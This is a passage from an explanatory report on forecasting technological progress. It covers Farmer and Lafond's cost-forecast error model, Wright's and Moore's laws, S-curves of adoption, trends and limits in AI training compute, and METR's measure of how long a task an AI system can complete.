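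The squared errors grew with lead time much as t + t²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between shocks. In their extended model, each year's change includes a new shock plus a fraction of the previous year's. If that fraction is 0.63, a shock that raises log cost by 0.10 this year raises it by another 0.063 next year, for a total of 0.163. The volatility of the yearly changes understates this combined effect because it is calculated as if the two increases were unrelated. Over long lead times, the correlation multiplies the variance by about 1.63²/(1 + 0.63²), or 1.9, and the typical error by 1.4. Some correlation is expected because many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk this way makes its successive changes correlated.

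Farmer and Lafond calibrated the figure of 0.63 by choosing the value that made the simulated errors match the real ones. When they estimated the correlation directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and the model with that value failed their statistical tests. The higher value probably also accounts for other causes of error, such as changes in the drift. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that the best value depended on the length of the record and the longest lead time. They took this as a sign that the parameters were changing or the model was wrong in some respect. Forecasters can still use 0.63 as a safety margin, because that single value made the simulated errors match the real ones at all twenty lead times, to within chance.

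Farmer and Lafond also tested whether growth rates were stationary. If they are, older data improve the estimate of the drift, so forecast errors should keep falling as the record gets longer. The errors should stop falling at some point if the drift keeps changing, because old data then mislead. When they raised m from 4 to 16, the errors fell roughly as a stationary process implies. For a forecast ten years ahead, the formula implies that this increase cuts the typical error by about a third. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test a larger m. The result supports steady growth rates over a decade or two, which is compatible with the changes of pace seen over a century of computing.

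Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were about as likely to be too high as too low, but beyond that, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Only 20 of the 53 series are long enough for a 12-year forecast and only nine for a 20-year one, so the longer-range result depends on a few technologies. It is consistent with some trends gradually slowing, which a random walk with constant drift does not account for.

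### Ten years ahead for the transistor

The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years of data, or 37 yearly changes. Ten years of that drift lower the logarithm of the cost by 5, so the median forecast is a fall to about 1/150 of the starting cost. The standard deviation of the forecast is the volatility times the square root of t + t²/m. Here t + t²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7, so the standard deviation is 0.24 × 3.56, or 0.86. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations each way, which is a factor of about 5.5 in cost, so it runs from roughly 1/27 to 1/820 of the starting cost.

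Correlated shocks widen the range to a factor of about 10 in either direction, from 1/15 to 1/1,500. For a forecast 10 years ahead (t = 10) based on five yearly changes (m = 5), t + t²/m is 10 + 20, so error in the estimated drift contributes twice as much variance as future shocks.

| Yearly changes | Shocks | 95% range if the volatility is known | 95% range if it also has to be estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
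| 37 | Independent | ×/÷ 5.3 | ×/÷ 5.7 |
| 37 | Correlated | ×/÷ 9.5 | ×/÷ 10 |
| 5 | Independent | ×/÷ 13 | ×/÷ 38 |
| 5 | Correlated | ×/÷ 29 | – |

The last cell is empty because the approximation for correlated shocks is unreliable when the volatility is estimated from so few changes. Even in the cell above it, with five changes and the same central forecast, the cost after ten years could be anywhere from a quarter of its starting value to less than a five-thousandth.

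The transistor improved so fast that even these large factors correspond to modest amounts of time. At the usual pace, a factor of 5.5 is about three and a half years of progress and a factor of 10 is about four and a half. The factor of 38 is more than seven years, which is a lot for a forecast made only ten years ahead.

The transistor is also less volatile than is typical for a technology that improves so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are more volatile, and a straight line fitted to the 53 gives a volatility of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. A technology that improves as fast as the transistor would typically have a volatility of 0.40. With independent shocks, its ten-year forecast range would be a factor of 18 either way, even with 37 yearly changes to estimate from. Nobody has a firm explanation for the relation, but Farmer and Lafond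 suggest that investors may trade risk against return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The cost of solar panels fluctuates by more than its average yearly decline, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their method gives a median of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.10. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Assuming independent shocks would have lowered that to about 1%, so the correction for correlation matters most for the outcomes that a planner would want to insure against.

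### When the trend breaks

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear structural breaks, and their results include the forecast errors from those breaks. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion holds on average over many technologies, but a forecast for a single technology can still be wrong if its progress stalls, as it did for processor clock speeds around 2005.

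Clock speed was not among the 53, but the formula can be applied to it. It had doubled every 2.7 years for 34 years, a drift of 0.26. Suppose its volatility was typical for that pace, about 0.22, and its shocks were correlated. A forecaster starting from 4 gigahertz in 2005 would have got these ranges:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 GHz | 4 to 56 GHz | About 4 to 6 GHz |
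| 2016 | 67 GHz | 7 to 630 GHz | About 4 to 6 GHz |

The range for 2010 barely includes the actual outcome. The industry roadmap's forecast for that year, 15.1 gigahertz, was near the median, so an engineer who had put this range around it would have had to allow for no growth. By 2016 the outcome was below the range. The formula allows for a run of bad luck around a constant drift, but here the drift had changed, so the forecast kept rising while the outcome did not.

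### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond left out 13 series, including American nuclear power, crude oil, gasoline, corn, cane sugar, Brazilian ethanol and gas pipelines. The cost of nuclear power roughly doubled or tripled over the period they plotted. They chose which series to keep by looking at each complete record, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. This filter tends to remove technologies that improved for six years and then stalled, even though they would have looked like good candidates for extrapolation when the forecast was made. The hindcasts therefore probably understate how often technologies improve less than expected.

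The filter is less of a problem for the error formula itself. The method extends whatever drift the recent data show, even if costs are rising or flat. The price of coal over 150 years, for instance, fits a random walk with no drift. The formula would fail for the 13 excluded technologies only if their errors were larger than their own volatilities imply. Farmer and Lafond reran the test on random halves of the 53 and got similar results, but this did not test the series they had already removed.

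Nuclear power also gives little reason to prefer expert forecasts to extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades. Extending the upward trend in costs would probably at least have got the direction right.

The missing series matter more for estimating how likely a technology is to keep improving. A fifth of the starting list showed no significant improvement, although some of those records cover only nine or ten years, too few to prove much. The starting list was also selective, because its compilers took what they could find in published studies, and researchers mostly publish cost curves for products that got cheaper. A technology that failed in its first few years rarely leaves a price series. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data, which come from the same database, probably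 have a "strong sample bias".

The sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which account for 39 of the 53 series, while computer hardware accounts for only four. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the price of the raw material for many of these products, so the hindcasts for these series do not cover that price rise.

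One flaw in the data makes the forecasts look less accurate, not more. A television set of 1970 was much better than one of 1950, but cost per set doesn't reflect the improvement. Farmer and Lafond expect that better measurement would make the forecasts more accurate. That is plausible for random errors in the data, but better measurement would not add the technologies that nobody recorded.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

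Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond tested, makes cost depend only on time. Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units made so far, doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If that is right, a forecaster should predict cost from cumulative production rather than from time.

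*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other rules on 62 technologies. One was Wright's law with a one-year delay. Another, from Goddard, used annual production, on the theory that large factories have lower running costs per unit. Nordhaus's rule combined time with cumulative production, and Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's combined cumulative with annual production.

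Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Rules that combined causes did not improve the forecasts. Nordhaus's combination fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. The other combination did badly at long lead times, which they attributed to its extra parameter. When records are short, a model with more parameters can more easily fit noise.

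Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Moore's and Wright's laws might be hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate and cost falls at a constant rate, every doubling of production takes the same number of years and cost falls by the same percentage each time, so both laws hold. In Lafond and colleagues' data on solar panels, for example, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and cost fell at 0.121. Production therefore doubled every 2.2 years, and cost fell 23% in that time. Estimating Wright's law directly also gives a 23% fall in cost per doubling.

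Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology they examined. Lafond and colleagues add that cumulative production is smoother than production, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. If production grows at 10% a year, the growth rate of the total fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth rate of production. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, cumulative production is therefore almost a straight line.

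When cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the error formula for Wright's law also reduces to K² × (t + t²/m), the same as for Moore's law. In hindcasts on 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's law slightly more accurate. But the Wright's law forecasts used the true future production figures. A real forecaster would have to forecast production too, and the added error could easily erase that small advantage.

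The two laws make different predictions when production leaves its trend. If a government suddenly doubled the growth of solar production through subsidies, Wright's law would predict faster cost reductions and Moore's law would predict no change in their pace. Lucas's objection applies here, since a subsidy is a change of policy. Nagy and colleagues' database had too few cases of irregular production to show which prediction is right. The correlation between production and cost also doesn't establish which causes the other. Production may lower costs, but lower prices also increase sales, and Lafond and colleagues cite work showing that some technologies improved substantially before anyone produced them in quantity. A forecaster who expects production to stay on trend can extrapolate from time alone with almost no loss of accuracy, but predicting what a subsidy would achieve requires knowing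 which way the causation runs.

### From falling costs to S-curves

Cost can keep falling by a constant percentage for a long time, but the use of a technology cannot keep growing that way once most potential users have it. For example, Farmer and Lafond noted in their paper that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy use had grown much more slowly. They calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if both trends continued. They called this only a rough extrapolation and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. In the mid-2020s, solar still supplied only a few percent.

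The Oxford group has since studied adoption as well as cost. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the group's statistical models of technological performance. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) collects growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Most such records follow an S-curve.

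It is hard to estimate the ceiling of an S-curve before the curve has visibly bent. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology that starts out growing at 30% a year still grows at 28.5% when it has reached 5% of its ceiling, and at 27% when it has reached 10%. Estimating the ceiling at the 5% stage depends on detecting that slowdown of 1.5 percentage points, which nobody could do in data as noisy as solar production's, where yearly growth has had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

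Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), finds that standard methods also tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Alexander's examples of people who predicted a flattening too early were hand-picked, but this finding gives a statistical reason to expect such mistakes from anyone who fits an S-curve to a young trend. Wagenvoort proposes simulating growth curves with a known ceiling, measuring how far the standard fit underestimates it, and correcting the estimate from real data accordingly.

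Wagenvoort and colleagues instead use the older technologies to inform forecasts for new ones. They found that the 120 curves had remarkably similar shapes. The best fit was a Bertalanffy–Richards curve, in which the levelling off need not mirror the take-off. In hindcasts, their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and starting when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. The range for a single forecast is still wide. They expect solar to supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year in 2050 (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), with a 90% range from 18 to 290. Wagenvoort's thesis, which uses nearly the same method, gives a similar median of roughly 80 but a considerably wider range, from 13 to 470.

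A factor of two over decades is much narrower than the ranges for transistor costs, but the comparison favors S-curves. A technology near its ceiling has little room left to grow, which limits the forecast error, while the range around a falling cost widens without limit. The database also includes only technologies that matured, so the 120 exclude any that stopped at what looked like the beginning of an S-curve. And forecasters can know only in hindsight that a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level at a given date.

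Wagenvoort and colleagues list AI among the transitions that such forecasts could help with. Their method would suit the number of people or companies using AI, which has an obvious upper limit. It is harder to apply to AI systems' capabilities, because no mature technology provides an upper limit for them.

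## The computing power used to train AI models

Forecasters extrapolate training compute because it is easier to count than data or research ideas, and because larger training runs have usually produced better models. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved. The record is less reliable than the one for chips because outsiders have to estimate most of the figures, and because the pace changed around 2010 and probably again around 2018.

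### How to estimate a training run

The most direct method is to count the arithmetic. A language model learns from text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly another four operations each, which makes six in all:

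training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI estimates 3 × 10²³.

If a developer keeps those numbers secret, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the utilisation (the share of the top speed that the chips actually reach). In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of one third, the chip-based method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, while counting the arithmetic gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. For the four other systems on which OpenAI tried both methods, the results differed by at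 most a factor of 1.5, though OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, an estimate that is off by a factor of two is off by about five months of growth. That error hardly matters over a decade, but it can badly distort a growth rate measured over a short period. Suppose training compute really grew 25-fold in two years. If the first estimate is twice the true value and the last is half the true value, growth appears to be only about sixfold, or 2.5x a year. With the opposite errors, it appears to be a hundredfold, or 10x a year.

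Both methods normally cover only the final training run. They leave out the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

### Growth since 1952

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (95% range: 17 to 29 months), close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months (range: 4 to 9 months) for all but the largest systems. The two ranges are far apart, so the change in trend is a clear structural break. It coincided with the spread of deep learning and the use of GPUs for training. Dating the break to 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the result.

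Four years earlier, OpenAI had found a much faster rate by fitting a line to 15 systems from 2012 to 2017. Computing power doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5x a year. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go, had used about 300,000 times as much computing power as AlexNet. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned that experiments growing at that pace would quickly become unaffordable.

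Growth nearly stopped soon afterward. Training GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much computing power as training AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, according to a comparison that Sevilla and colleagues cite. At the 2018 rate, it would have taken 550 times as much.

The gap between the extrapolated trend and actual training runs kept widening. By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Growth of 11.5x a year would have led to a training run of about 2.6 × 10³¹ operations by July 2025. That month the AI company xAI released Grok 4, whose training run is the largest that Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The extrapolation was about 50,000 times too high. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, so at the same cost per operation the extrapolated run would have cost $25 trillion, more than a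 fifth of world output.

Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 systems from the same years and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. They offer two explanations for the slower growth that followed. The first is that a single fast trend slowed down after 2017. The second, which they prefer, is that in late 2015 a few companies began spending far more than anyone had before. This raised the largest training runs to at least a hundred times the size of ordinary ones, and from then on the computing power used in the largest runs doubled only about every ten months.

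If Sevilla and colleagues are right, OpenAI's rate combined steady growth with a jump that could happen only once. A hundredfold jump spread over OpenAI's five and a quarter years equals growth of 2.4x a year, and removing it leaves about 4.8x, close to Epoch AI's current figure. But the evidence for a separate group of large systems is fairly weak. The researchers first picked out those systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that matched, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

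Farmer and Lafond's error formula would have shown in 2018 that five years of data could not support a useful forecast for 2025. For a forecast 7.75 years ahead based on 5.25 years of data, the standard deviation of the error is 4.4 times the yearly volatility. A 95% range would have included the actual outcome if the volatility was about 1.26, meaning that growth in a typical year differed from the trend by a factor of 3.5. Their fitted relation between speed and volatility gives an even higher volatility of 1.9 for something that grows 11.5x a year, although no technology in their data grew nearly that fast.

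In 2024, Epoch AI measured the growth in training compute again, using three times as many estimates as in 2022. It found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year, among models that were in the ten largest when released. For notable models overall, it found steady growth of 4.1x a year since 2010 and no convincing break. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as atypical. Including them makes the slowdown sharper, with growth of only 3.3x a year after 2018.

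| Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | Notable systems | 1.5x | 21.3 months |
| 2012–2017 | OpenAI's 15 systems | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
| 2010–2022 | All but the largest | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| 2015–2022 | The largest | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| 2018–2024 | Ten largest at release | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| 2020–2026 | Leading language models | 5x | 5.2 months |

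Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small compared with existing hardware, so developers could expand quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. If so, the growth from 2012 to 2017 was a period of catching up that had to end once experiments were as large as the available hardware allowed.

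Epoch AI recommended growth of 4x to 5x a year in training compute as the baseline for forecasts. Starting from GPT-3, that range gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ operations for Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁵. This doesn't properly test the forecasting method, because the growth rate came from data that included Gemini Ultra. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have measured growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest. The lower rate gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Gemini Ultra, just over a third of Epoch AI's estimate, and the higher rate gives 2.7 × 10²⁶, more than five times the estimate.

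Grok 4 is a better test because it came out more than a year after Epoch AI settled on its range of 4x to 5x growth a year. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at those rates gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations for July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. The forecast was accurate, but it covered a short period and only one model.

### Chips, time and money

The computing power used in a training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, uses faster chips or trains for longer. For the early years, these factors can be separated using OpenAI's worked examples. AlexNet used two chips for about five and a half days. About four years later, Google researchers used 800 chips for 28 days on Neural Architecture Search, a system that designs other AI models. Because the three factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its increase divided by the logarithm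 of the total increase. The yearly figures for the later period come from Epoch AI.

| Factor | AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search | Share | Largest models since 2018, per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 400x | 70% | 1.69x | 41% |
| Speed of each chip | 2.7x | 11% | 1.41x | 27% |
| Length of the run | 5.1x | 19% | 1.53x | 33% |

Two systems are too few to represent a whole period, but OpenAI also attributes most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel. Longer training runs have contributed much more since 2018.

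Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, and a developer who starts later can use better ones. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year. The useful training from a run of T years is then proportional to T × g⁻ᵀ, which is largest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed 1.4x a year to the growth in training compute since 2020. If nothing replaced that contribution, growth would fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year.

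Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in how much computing each dollar buys. Before 2010, training compute grew about as fast as chips improved, so spending on the largest runs cannot have risen much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training has since grown 3.5x a year while training compute has grown 5x. Each dollar therefore buys about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, and higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth. That share includes spending on longer runs, since developers pay for every hour of chip time.

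Spending cannot continue to grow at that rate for long. If a run cost $500 million in 2025 and the cost rose 3.5x a year, it would reach $6 billion in 2027 and $260 billion in 2030. By 2035 a single run would cost more than the world now produces in a year. If spending instead stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that this has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, almost exactly the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. At that rate, training compute would double every 20 months instead of every five.

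### Electricity, memory chips and capital

The computing power of the clusters that developers train on has grown more slowly than that of the training runs. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had risen 2.5x a year, their hardware cost 1.9x and their power use 2.0x. Training runs have also become 1.5x longer each year, which accounts for much of the difference, since the growth in performance and run length together increases the computing power per run by about 3.8x a year. In March 2025 the leading supercomputer was xAI's Colossus, which had cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. No existing industrial site uses that much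 power, so Pilz and colleagues expect companies to spread training runs over several locations.

Construction has since outpaced that trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest data centre, Colossus 2, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, it should reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by then, so another site would have to reach about 6 million for the trend to continue.

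Electricity will probably not stop the growth in training compute before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and judges that construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. It also cites an estimate that developers could train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's computing power by 2030, and says that current growth implies a 10,000-fold increase. But a 10,000-fold increase over seven years is 3.7x a year. At Epoch AI's rate of 5x a year, the increase would be 78,000-fold, which is close to the 100,000-fold increase estimated to be possible.

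The supply of parts may run short sooner. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory chips placed beside it, and advanced packaging to join the pieces together. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of the production of advanced logic chips. AI companies can still take logic production away from phones and laptops, but other industries use little of the memory and packaging they need. Making more of either requires new factories, which take years to build. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

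OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about 4x a year and the world's about 3x. If the two companies started with a combined share of 20% and both grew at OpenAI's pace, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

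To keep growing 4x a year at that point, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Epoch AI expects that spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of current world output, and Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Any further increase in spending would then depend on savings, borrowing or outside investors.

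*Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls, raises the possibility that growth at the frontier may already be slowing for lack of power, capital and data. Spending figures do not yet show a slowdown. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

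### Why the trend is now hard to check

Developers of closed models, which the public can use but not download, no longer publish the figures behind these estimates, and Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of such models after early 2025. If growth had continued at 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest training run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by November 2026. Without disclosures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether any run was that large.

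Training compute has also become harder to interpret. Each new GPT model had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue that pattern. But GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

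Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it on chosen tasks and examples. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to make models reason at length before answering, and with these methods the same amount of post-training improved performance far more. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

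Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would grow from a hundredth of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months. Further increases in post-training would then make total training compute much larger, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more of it than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders would again have to estimate how much compute was used to train it.

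Whether the trend held in these years therefore depends on which models are counted, the largest or the best. The largest training runs grew about 5x a year. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. A forecast about "frontier models" could be right or badly wrong depending on which group the forecaster meant.

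Final training runs are also only a small part of the computing behind a model. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total computing costs for 2024 with the cost of the final runs for the models it released, and concluded that most of the computing went to experiments. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its main model in 2025 took a smaller final run. A large model can also write training material for a small one, and there is no agreement on whether the large model's training should count towards the small one's total.

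A company's total computing capacity is easier to check than the computing power it uses for training. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this is equivalent to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, which is growth of roughly 4x a year. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity could be checked as long as the company keeps publishing it. But the total includes the chips that answer users' questions, so it can keep rising even if training runs stop growing.

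## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

Unlike training compute, which is an input, METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, expressed as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. If the horizon keeps doubling every few months, models that can do an afternoon's work will soon be able to do a month's, and a forecaster can estimate when. That estimate depends heavily on which years of data the forecaster uses. Checking it requires tasks that take people weeks, and METR's task set had almost none until November 2026.

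### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, and times them. The tasks range from looking up a fact to training an image classifier that resists tampering. A program scores the answers. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid timing.

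An AI model then attempts each task six times with the same instructions. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

t is the human time for a task, and p is the probability that the model completes it. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

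Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. It would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less, so a model with a one-hour horizon can't reliably complete one-hour tasks.

A model with a one-hour time horizon may consistently succeed on some one-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)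 found that repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. METR therefore learns much less from six attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of six tasks.

The human times measure how long the tasks take someone new to the work, such as a freelancer. An employee who knew the project would usually be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a clear test of success. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks.

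### The trend since 2019

METR's first data set, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019. GPT-3.5, from 2022, could handle tasks of about 30 seconds. METR (2026) updated its tests in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and got these values for later models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
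|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the lower end, or about two doublings. A range that wide makes it hard to tell from a single model whether growth has sped up or slowed down. The evidence for the trend comes from many models and is strong because GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are more than six doublings apart.

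Measured time horizons have kept rising since January. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on a revised set of tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that growth was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Both figures are secondhand, from the news site The Information.

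### How the starting year changes the forecast

Kwa and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's January 2026 table gives a different doubling time for each starting year. Extending each of them from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives these forecasts:

| Data used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches a work month (167 hours) |
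|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The fastest forecast is almost five times the slowest after one year and 23 times the slowest after two. The statistical uncertainty within a window is smaller. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 57 hours for November 2026. That range leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of 2023 as the starting year. METR gives no range for the window since 2024, which covers less than two years.

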